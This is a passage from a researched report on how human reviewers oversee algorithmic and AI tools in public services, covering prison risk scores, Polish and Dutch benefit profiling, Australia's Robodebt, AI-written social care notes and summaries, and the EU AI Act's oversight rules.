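An audit by the Spanish firm Dribia found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). But it found that the tool failed to detect the high risk of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison. Staff could correct for a consistent error like this if they knew about it.

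Staff often have no valid rating to review. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79 percent had no current assessment, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners…* (2025). Either staff had never assessed them or the assessment had expired after six months.

In an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, participants predicted whether former prisoners would return to prison within two years. They included members of the public, students, and professionals who use the real tool. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) reports that the algorithm's support made their predictions more accurate. As in the American trials, higher average accuracy does not show that people noticed the tool's mistakes.

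### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Poland has the lowest recorded override rate of the three. From 2014 to 2019 its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave every piece of information a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers, according to the German research institute HIIG. About 2 percent of people ended up in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

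Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. As with VioGén, clerks might have changed the result by choosing different answers, so the rate may understate their influence. Still, a set of fixed answers is unlikely to have put 99 percent of people in the right group.

AlgorithmWatch gives two main reasons for the low rate: clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a result. The labour ministry had presented the software as advice and allowed clerks to override it. But it also wanted offices to standardise their decisions more, and overrides worked against that aim.

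Unemployed people could have pointed out some of the mistakes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for unemployed people to have a right to appeal against their profile.

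## Benefit checks in the Netherlands and Australia: reviewers without reasons, and review removed

Polish clerks at least knew the answers behind a person's profile, because they had typed them in. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims did not know why the computer had picked a claim. In Australia, the government removed most officials from the process, and a computer raised debts against welfare recipients, who then had to prove they owed nothing.

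### One application for childcare benefit

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of daycare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96 percent for the poorest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family that received too much must repay the excess.

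The Dutch benefits office introduced a "risk classification model" for childcare benefit applications in 2013. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined the model in its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Developers trained the model on past correct and incorrect applications, and it used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare. Each indicator carried points, and the model turned the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

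If the mother's score is low, the software approves the application without an official seeing it, but if the score is high, an official checks the application by hand. Staff told the data protection authority that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to officials. The benefits office had given the national ombudsman a slightly different account, in which officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring of the rest.

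The official could ask the mother for documents and hold back her money in the meantime, while she still had a daycare bill to pay. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended payments, but the tax authority says selection could delay them.

According to both reports, the official did not learn why the model had picked the application. The tax authority confirmed this in writing. The official could not see whether the mother's score came from the distance to the daycare, her citizenship or something else.

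Citizenship was one of the indicators. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, but never enough by itself to produce a high score. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, though surviving documents confirm its use only from March 2016. It dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors. The data protection authority judged its use unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had no list of reasons in which they could have seen "not a Dutch citizen" and objected to it or ignored it.

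According to the director, the model was meant to catch mistakes before the office paid, so that families would not face large repayments a year later. That was a reasonable purpose, and it could have helped people in a system that pays first and checks afterwards.

### Why a bare flag cannot be tested

The official could check the mother's papers but could not see why the model had flagged her. If the model had used an old address and placed her 80 kilometres from the daycare, an official who saw that distance would have spotted the mistake in seconds. Without it, an official whose file looked fine could not tell whether the model was wrong or they had missed something. A cautious official would probably ask for another document. A margin of error, which the child welfare screens also lack, would not have helped.

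Officials who look long enough at an application will often find a fault. Suppose that 30 percent of all applications have a small one, such as a missing signature, and that the model is no better than random selection. Officials who check 100 selected applications will find faults in about 30 of them, so the model will appear to work. To discover that it is useless, they would also have to check 100 applications it had not selected and find faults in about 30 of those. But the software approved low-scoring applications automatically, so officials had no ordinary reason to open them.

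Call screeners in Allegheny County were in a better position than the Dutch officials, who received a file only because the model had selected it. The screeners weren't given reasons for the scores either, but they handled calls with low scores as well as high ones, and they read each file before they saw its score.

Being selected could also count against a family later. The office kept training the model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If these included the results of manual checks, a fault that an official found in a selected family's file would have made similar families look riskier, while the same fault in an unchecked file would have had no effect. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, and being on it raised a family's childcare risk score, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. An unconfirmed suspicion could therefore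 lead to a check.

The final step did not involve the model. Amnesty International reports that officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the office automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without looking for evidence of either. A parent with the second label could not repay in instalments, and the office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

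Low-income families exceeded these thresholds most easily because they received the most benefit. Over a missing signature or a late payment of their own share, parents could have to repay everything they had received and lose all future benefit. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. People lost their homes, fell ill or divorced. When parents asked which document was missing or what they had done wrong, the office often refused to tell them. The official handling the case could not have told them why the computer had selected them.

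### A year's wages in half a year

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) includes the commission's overview of the scheme.

Robodebt compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office, which required no predictive model. When the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system usually spread the reported pay evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

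In an invented case with simplified rules, a woman is out of work from July to December and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. In January she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, tells the agency and stops receiving benefits. When the Australian tax year ends in June, she has earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports the $26,000 and gives the whole tax year as the period. The system spreads the money over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each one, including the 13 in which she had no job. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight:

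benefit due on $1,000 = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

supposed overpayment = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850

The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

With the right dates, the system would have spread her wages over January to June and found no debt, but employers only had to give the tax year. Even with the right dates, averaging could still produce a false debt for someone with uneven hours. A person who earns $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to no benefit for the first and $500 for the second. If the system averages their pay to $1,000 a fortnight, it calculates an entitlement of only $50 for each. High pay in one fortnight can only reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero, but averaging moves some of the pay into fortnights when the person needed help and reduces the benefit for those too.

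For this reason, the law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. A researcher who advised the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### The checks that went

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large mismatches for review. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide exact pay details. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

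Under Robodebt, the department accepted the employer's total unless the recipient disproved it. It wanted the whole process to happen online with as little staff work as possible, because most of the expected savings depended on this. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year.

The job of finding payslips moved from the department, which could legally require employers to answer, to people who could only ask. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. The scheme went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

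Many people never answered the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. Under the old system, an officer could still have contacted the employer, but when someone didn't reply, Robodebt averaged their income and raised a debt. Answering could be just as risky, because people who confirmed the yearly total, which was often right, weren't warned that the system would then average it.

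By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

According to the Commission's report, the government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off a total of $1.751 billion in debts. A 2022 Senate inquiry report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the unlawful debts at about $1.73 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

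### Who noticed, and what happened to them

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 with concerns about debts based on averaged income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded, and she retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports.

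Taylor knew what was wrong with the system but could not stop it from producing debts, whereas the Allegheny screeners corrected many wrong scores without knowing that their tool was broken.

Senior officials received the same warning many times:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
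| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a welfare council described wrong debts, and one report linked the scheme to a young man's suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and said nothing had changed |
| 2017 onwards | A tribunal cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not allowed | Officials never had it finalised or acted on it |
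| March 2019 | Government lawyers said averaging could not prove the debt in the *Masterton* court case | Human Services recalculated that debt as zero and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government settled a second case, *Amato*, and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal was most people's best chance of independent review, and in individual cases it worked. But it did not publish decisions at this level, so one person's success did not help others. The department chose to obey each decision and carry on as before, rather than appeal and risk a ruling that applied to everyone. It first responded to *Masterton* in a similar way, by removing the debt that the court would have examined.

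The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated and reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information available. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report, and Social Services had at first withheld its 2014 legal advice. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful, and it became a reason to ignore other warnings.

Senior officials faced consequences only later. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services, had breached the code of conduct 12 times, according to The New Daily (2024). Among other failings, she had not responded properly to whistleblower complaints and had created a culture that prevented scrutiny. The commissioner found 13 breaches by her successor, Renée Leon. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving frontline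 staff better ways to raise problems and requiring managers to respond. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

The Dutch errors came out in a similar way. In April 2017 someone told the data protection authority that the benefits office recorded the second nationality of Dutch parents and might be using nationality to decide whom to check. The tax authority denied both in July. In August the national ombudsman criticised the benefits office's harsh treatment of 232 families. The office's director admitted nearly two years after the tax authority's denial that the denial had been wrong or incomplete.

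Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw revealed the nationality investigation in May 2019, and members of parliament demanded answers (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations*, 2019). A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. According to Amnesty International, the authorities had ignored earlier warnings from whistleblowers, lawyers and the ombudsman, among others.

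By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed another fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

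Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator found about half of the tax authority algorithms it examined to be unjustified and discriminatory. The tax authority considers this exaggerated, because the regulator only "questions" in its letter whether they are lawful. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

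### Over-trust or bad rules

The algorithm in the Dutch scandal did discriminate, but it can explain only part of the harm often blamed on it. If it sent officials 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2018, it sent 7,200 in total, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who came forward. The true number would be higher if officials really checked every score above 0.8. Even so, many families probably came under suspicion in other ways.

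Officials did much of the profiling themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The government also admitted that parents with dual nationality were more likely to be investigated. The citizenship indicator cannot explain this for parents who held both Dutch and another nationality, because the model counted them as Dutch.

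Most of the damage came from the rules applied after selection. Even if the model had picked only applications with real mistakes, a family could still have lost years of benefits over a signature. Under milder rules, a family flagged by mistake would have faced only a letter and a late payment. The model mattered because it determined which families faced these rules, and the missing reasons made it hard for anyone to see why those families had been selected.

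It is less clear how much officials overtrusted the model. Judging that would require knowing how many selected applications they cleared, and whether they treated the same faults more leniently in files the model had not selected. They also had a motive to find fraud that was unrelated to trust, because the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods.

Over-trust explains even less about Robodebt. The calculation was simple division, and the government's own lawyers had explained what was wrong with it before the scheme began. The officials who kept the scheme going were protecting a budget measure, and some hid the legal problem. Automation made it easy to repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times, and it removed the officer who would have phoned the employer.

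Putting an officer back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still raised debts from the tax data if people did not reply. Later, when the website failed, the department hired many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. These staff could talk to recipients, but averaged pay still counted as proof of a debt. The old review had protected people because officers had to look for evidence of what someone had actually earned before sending a bill.

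## AI-written notes and summaries in social work and safeguarding

Robodebt calculated debts, and an officer with the right payslips could show that a debt was wrong. Social workers and safeguarding officials now also review text written by software, such as notes of a home visit or a summary of a case file. Errors in text are harder to find than errors in a single number, because a page of notes contains dozens of claims and any one can be wrong while the rest are right.

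Suppose a mother tells a social worker that her partner moved out in March and that she is afraid he will come back. An AI-written note might add that he has stopped drinking, which nobody said. It might omit her fear or soften it to "some concern about future contact". A screener in Allegheny County who saw a score of 3 for a family with nine earlier reports could tell that something was odd. Someone reviewing this note would not notice the errors unless they had been in the room or went back to a recording, because the invented sentence reads like the true ones and nothing in the note shows that her fear was omitted or softened.

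The best reviewer is therefore the worker who made the visit, as long as they check the note while they still remember the conversation. A manager who signs it off later can usually judge only whether it makes sense.

### Transcription tools in social care

AI transcription tools record a conversation, convert it to text and use a language model to write it up as a case note, an assessment or minutes. British councils have adopted them quickly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Christian charity CARE, puts the number of local authorities using such tools in social care at 85. The true number is probably higher, because *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 used a single tool in 2025.

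Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studied the tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools, and some with senior managers and technical experts. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the results in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

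Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents and saved several hours a week, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few said they could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

They had also found serious errors. One social worker's draft described signs of suicidal thoughts that had never come up in the conversation. CARE writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the worker deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or focused on the weather and somebody's pets when the important point was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent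 a lot of time rewriting it.

None of the social workers said that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen likely errors in their colleagues' records. We would expect this if people miss errors in their own records, and it means that interviews cannot show how common the errors are. Councils' own evaluations seldom help, because most measure time saved, not the quality of the records.

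The social workers accepted that checking the drafts was their job, but had no shared idea of what it involved. Some skimmed a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Rules on where to use the tools also differ. Some councils ban them from statutory work, and some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children.

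In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area in Scotland, explained its fairly strict rules. A worker must edit every note, take responsibility for it and copy it into the council's records by hand. Line managers then do a further check. The software, Magic Notes, cannot write to the council's records, and Morgan would refuse to use a version that could.

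Part of that further check is making sure notes are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. This is good for a child who may one day read their file, but it checks the style of the notes and not the facts. The council also gave the developer 10 to 20 examples of its best case notes to imitate, and a false sentence is harder to spot when it matches the council's own style than when it sounds like a chatbot.

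The council has the developer delete recordings and transcripts within 90 days. There are good privacy reasons for this, but once the recordings and transcripts are gone, a manager who doubts a sentence in the notes can only ask the people who were there.

### The doll in the court report

In the Australian state of Victoria, a manager signed a document without catching an error that could have been found without having met the family. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes the case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

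The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether the child needed protection. One part of the report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence of how well the parents supported the child's development.

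The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after the department submitted it, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of another hearing. The lawyer noticed strange language and a weak risk assessment, and suspected that someone had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the error did not change what the department or the court decided.

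The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, and said they always checked and corrected its output. OVIC does not explain why the manager missed the contradiction. The manager may not have known that software had written part of the report, although the worker's use of ChatGPT had been well known in the team for three or four months.

The report's style helped suggest to the lawyer that ChatGPT had been used. Parts of it were oddly flattering to the parents, and some of the spelling was American. The department had to rely on similar clues when it searched for other cases. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the same work unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. They sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor social work, which they also found in the unit. The figure of 100 is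 therefore not a reliable count of errors or of documents written with ChatGPT.

One of the suspect documents described a family's home with empty pizza boxes on the kitchen counters, a musty smell and mildew on the bathroom walls. The worker may have seen all this, or may have typed "house very untidy" and the model supplied the rest. Nobody who had not been there could tell from the text, and the department could not see what staff had typed into ChatGPT. Its logs showed only that nearly 900 employees, or 13 percent of its staff, had visited the website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

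OVIC concluded that guidance alone could not control the risks in child protection. It ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools at work and to block ChatGPT and 14 similar services from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. The department also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, watch for new tools to block, and report to OVIC every six months.

The order dealt with two problems. The worker had sent a family's private details to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and had put false information before a court. A council that buys a tool under a proper contract can largely solve the first problem, but it still needs someone to check the tool's text for errors like the one about the doll.

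### Summaries of barring referrals

When none of the reviewers were present at the events in a case, they can check a summary only against the file. This is the situation at the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and it is a crime for them to seek such work. Under DBS guidance, employers should refer someone to the service if they believe the person has harmed a vulnerable person or might do so.

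In October 2026 DBS published a record of its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool on the government's algorithmic transparency register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes much of the record. The tool summarises every referral that arrives through the online portal, and the caseworker receives the summary when they first open the case.

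The software uses three models, all running on Amazon's Bedrock platform. One from Nvidia writes captions for images, and one from Amazon helps search the evidence for relevant passages. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B then writes the summary, citing the source document for each point. DBS states that nobody uses the data to train the models, and that caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before".

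These caseworkers do triage, the first look at a referral. About 16 of them handle about 1,200 cases a month, which is 75 each, or three to four per working day. That leaves around two hours per case, before subtracting time for meetings and holidays. Just reading a 60-page file with 500 words per page would take about two hours. Many files may be much shorter, but the caseworkers have little time for the long ones.

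DBS identifies over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and responds with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. It also runs two automated checks on the text, which test whether each statement follows from the evidence and whether it goes beyond the passages the search found.

Both checks deal only with what is in the summary, and Illingworth points out that neither tests whether the search found the right passages. Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant includes a letter on page 31 in which an earlier school raised the same concern. If the search misses the letter, the model never receives it. The summary will still pass both checks, because it will contain nothing false and all its citations will lead to the right documents. A caseworker can click on a citation to test a sentence, but no citation will lead them to a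 letter that the summary omits.

The omission could also be harder to correct. If DBS proposes to bar someone, it sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a false accusation. If a caseworker closes a dangerous person's case at triage, that person has no reason to complain, and the children they later work with do not know about the referral.

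DBS has not published how accurate the summaries are. It tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on roughly 140 real cases. Even if the testers had found no serious errors in those 140 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 2 percent, or 25 cases a month. According to the record, the tool is in "public beta", which means DBS is still developing it while staff use it on real cases.

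One simple safeguard would be to show caseworkers the summary after they have read the file. Screeners in Allegheny County read the file before they see a score, and Douglas County's teams reach a preliminary decision before they see one. DBS shows the summary first, so it can shape what a caseworker looks for in the evidence. A caseworker who had already read the file would be more likely to notice that the letter on page 31 was missing from the summary, though the summary would then save them less time.

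The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used a similar tool since April 2026 to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 of the summaries and 45 (22 percent) failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so it is unclear how serious the failures were. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries from April to July, and that error rates were higher than in the pilot. If the experts chose summaries at random, they would have caught about 3 in every 1,000 faulty ones.

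Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. The tool is not on the transparency register, although the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out a plan to complete the missing records within a year.

The figures show that a summary tool can do worse in daily use than in its pilot, which is a good reason for DBS to publish the results of its own quality checks. We cannot infer from these figures how often DBS summaries are wrong, because the two tools use different models and source documents.

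### What models miss in case notes

Reviewers cannot see some errors even if they read everything. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports on a study, led by Sam Rickman, of AI-generated summaries of care records. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men. The summaries more often omitted women's similar needs or described those needs in milder terms.

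A social worker who reads that a woman "manages well with some help" may find nothing to correct, because the sentence is defensible. People can see the bias only by comparing many summaries. Before buying a tool, an agency could test for it by running the same notes through the software twice, changing only the person's gender. Individual social workers would find this difficult, and according to LSE it is unclear which models councils are using.

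Language models can help staff search old notes as well as summarise them. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this with a large child welfare agency in Canada. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families longer than they needed. Its caseworkers agree a service plan with each family within about a month of taking them on. One objective in a plan might be for the children to grow up with parents who resolve conflicts in a healthy way, and a related activity might be for the father to learn to control his anger.

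The researchers wanted to see whether software could track progress towards such goals in the caseworkers' later notes. They first used a program called BERTopic to sort the plans and notes into topics, to see which goals came up again in the notes. They then used Llama 3.1 to pick out the notes with information relevant to the plan. They could run this language model locally, which protected the families' privacy. To judge how well the model did, they labelled the same notes by hand.

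Moon and colleagues conclude that such tools could alert caseworkers to progress on a plan or departures from it. But the tools failed to detect developments that take a trained social worker's judgement to recognise, and staff most wanted help with these. For example, it is easy to match a note that a father attended an anger management course to the goal in his plan, but much harder to tell from several months of notes whether his children are still afraid of him.

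Searching has one advantage over summarising: the caseworker reads the original note. An irrelevant result wastes a minute of their time, but if the model misses an important note, they have the same problem as the DBS caseworker with the missing letter.

### Whether the saved time depends on not checking

Politicians have promoted these tools mainly as a way to save time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* notes that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, claimed AI could almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork. Whether that is possible depends on how thoroughly social workers check the AI's output.

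Suppose a social worker needs 45 minutes to write up a one-hour visit by hand. At an ordinary talking speed, the transcript would be about 9,000 words and take 38 minutes to read. The times for the first two checks below are guesses.

| How the worker checks the AI's note | Time taken | Time saved | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims it | 2 minutes | 43 minutes | Glaring errors, such as a wrong name |
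| Reads every line and corrects it from memory | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | Invented or missing facts, if the worker remembers them |
| Does this and reads the whole transcript | 58 minutes | None (13 minutes lost) | Nearly everything except words the software misheard |
| Does this and replays the recording instead | 80 minutes | None (35 minutes lost) | Nearly everything |

In this example, a full check against the source takes longer than writing the note, so much of the time saved depends on not checking fully. But nobody checks a handwritten note against a recording either, and a tired social worker writing on Friday about a Tuesday visit will also leave things out. Parker allows that AI-written notes may prove as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. To find out, researchers would have to compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits. Parker writes that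 independent, systematic evaluations of the tools are lacking.

Correcting a draft from memory is a reasonable compromise if the worker does it the same day. It is a poor one for a manager, who has no memory of the visit, and it is impossible for a DBS caseworker. DBS requires its caseworkers to review all the source material, so the summary can help them find their way around a file, but if it saves them much reading, they are probably not following the rule. Illingworth goes further and describes the tool as a decision that the work does not deserve the time it takes a person to read the pages. That is unfair to DBS, given its rule, but DBS would need to publish how long caseworkers spend reading the evidence to show that they follow it.

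Morgan, answering for Dumfries and Galloway, said that checking may sometimes take as long as writing the record would have, "and that to me is okay". Staff in the council's pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average, but the pilot covered a single team, and the council has not yet repeated its earlier study of how staff spend their time. It trained 1,100 people and let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. The tool presumably helps these people most, so the others might save less time.

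Morgan also promised not to use the saved hours to give social workers more cases, as some other areas have done. This matters for accuracy because if a worker saves five hours a week by skimming and the council fills those hours with new families, the worker can return to careful checking only by working overtime. Parker also argues that councils should protect the saved time for review. One team leader in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study thought higher caseloads or shorter appointments might come later.

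Better software will make careful checking harder to keep up. A worker who reviews ten notes a week will find a serious error about once a week if one note in ten has one, but only about once a year if the rate is one in 500. After months of clean drafts, automation bias is likely to set in. When a webinar attendee asked whether staff would become complacent as the tools improved, Morgan replied that they must not, and that good quality assurance had to prevent it. A manager could check whether this is happening by comparing a few notes each month with their transcripts before the 90 days are up. DBS could have someone read a few complete files without the summary and then list what the summary left out.

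The public seems to care a great deal about this check. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care*, ran a survey experiment with carers in England recruited through an online panel. Each read about a care assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when the story did not mention a check. When it did, participants rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information to make a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. Participants knew that the social worker had checked the summary, but not how long the check took.

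## The European duty of human oversight, and experiments that test it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, requires that people can oversee any system it classes as "high-risk", which includes many public systems. But this duty does not apply until December 2027 and may not cover child protection scores. In experiments, people who could overrule a system have often let its mistakes through.

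### What developers and agencies must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The current text of the design rule, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

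Article 14 explicitly names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty mainly on providers, although many causes of the bias lie in the workplace. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias and not a reduction in it.

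Both criticisms fit the cases in earlier sections. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a Polish job centre clerk more time or stop a supervisor from resenting overrides. Awareness is also hard to test, because it is much easier for a regulator to check that staff attended training than to check whether they still look for errors six months later.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum time and leaves agencies free to organise their own resources, so a team with 15 minutes per report might comply.

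Agencies must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such monitoring might have exposed Allegheny County's scoring fault. Agencies must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that fault lasted 30 months. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could not trace when such errors began or which families they affected.

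People must learn that an agency is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, though Article 26 does not require the agency to tell them their score. (Police systems follow separate rules.)

The legislators wrote a stricter rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on street cameras, and not for risk scores. An agency may act on a biometric match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

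### The new timetable

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses discussed here. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The legislators explained that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

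Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces a risk tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply. The agency would also have a reason to postpone improvements that might count as a significant change.

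The amendment also softened a rule for organisations that use any kind of AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, and now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge. The training requirement in Article 26 still applies to high-risk systems.

### Whether child protection scores are covered

Outside regulated products such as medical devices, a system counts as high-risk only if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes this list as exhaustive. A use stays on the list even if the agency has a person make the final decision.

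The list does not name child protection. It does include systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or that help to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The draft's examples include social assistance, housing support and childcare. But a hotline score helps decide whether to investigate a family, and an investigation is not a benefit that a parent applies for. If the same score determined which families received home visits or other help, the case for including it would be much stronger.

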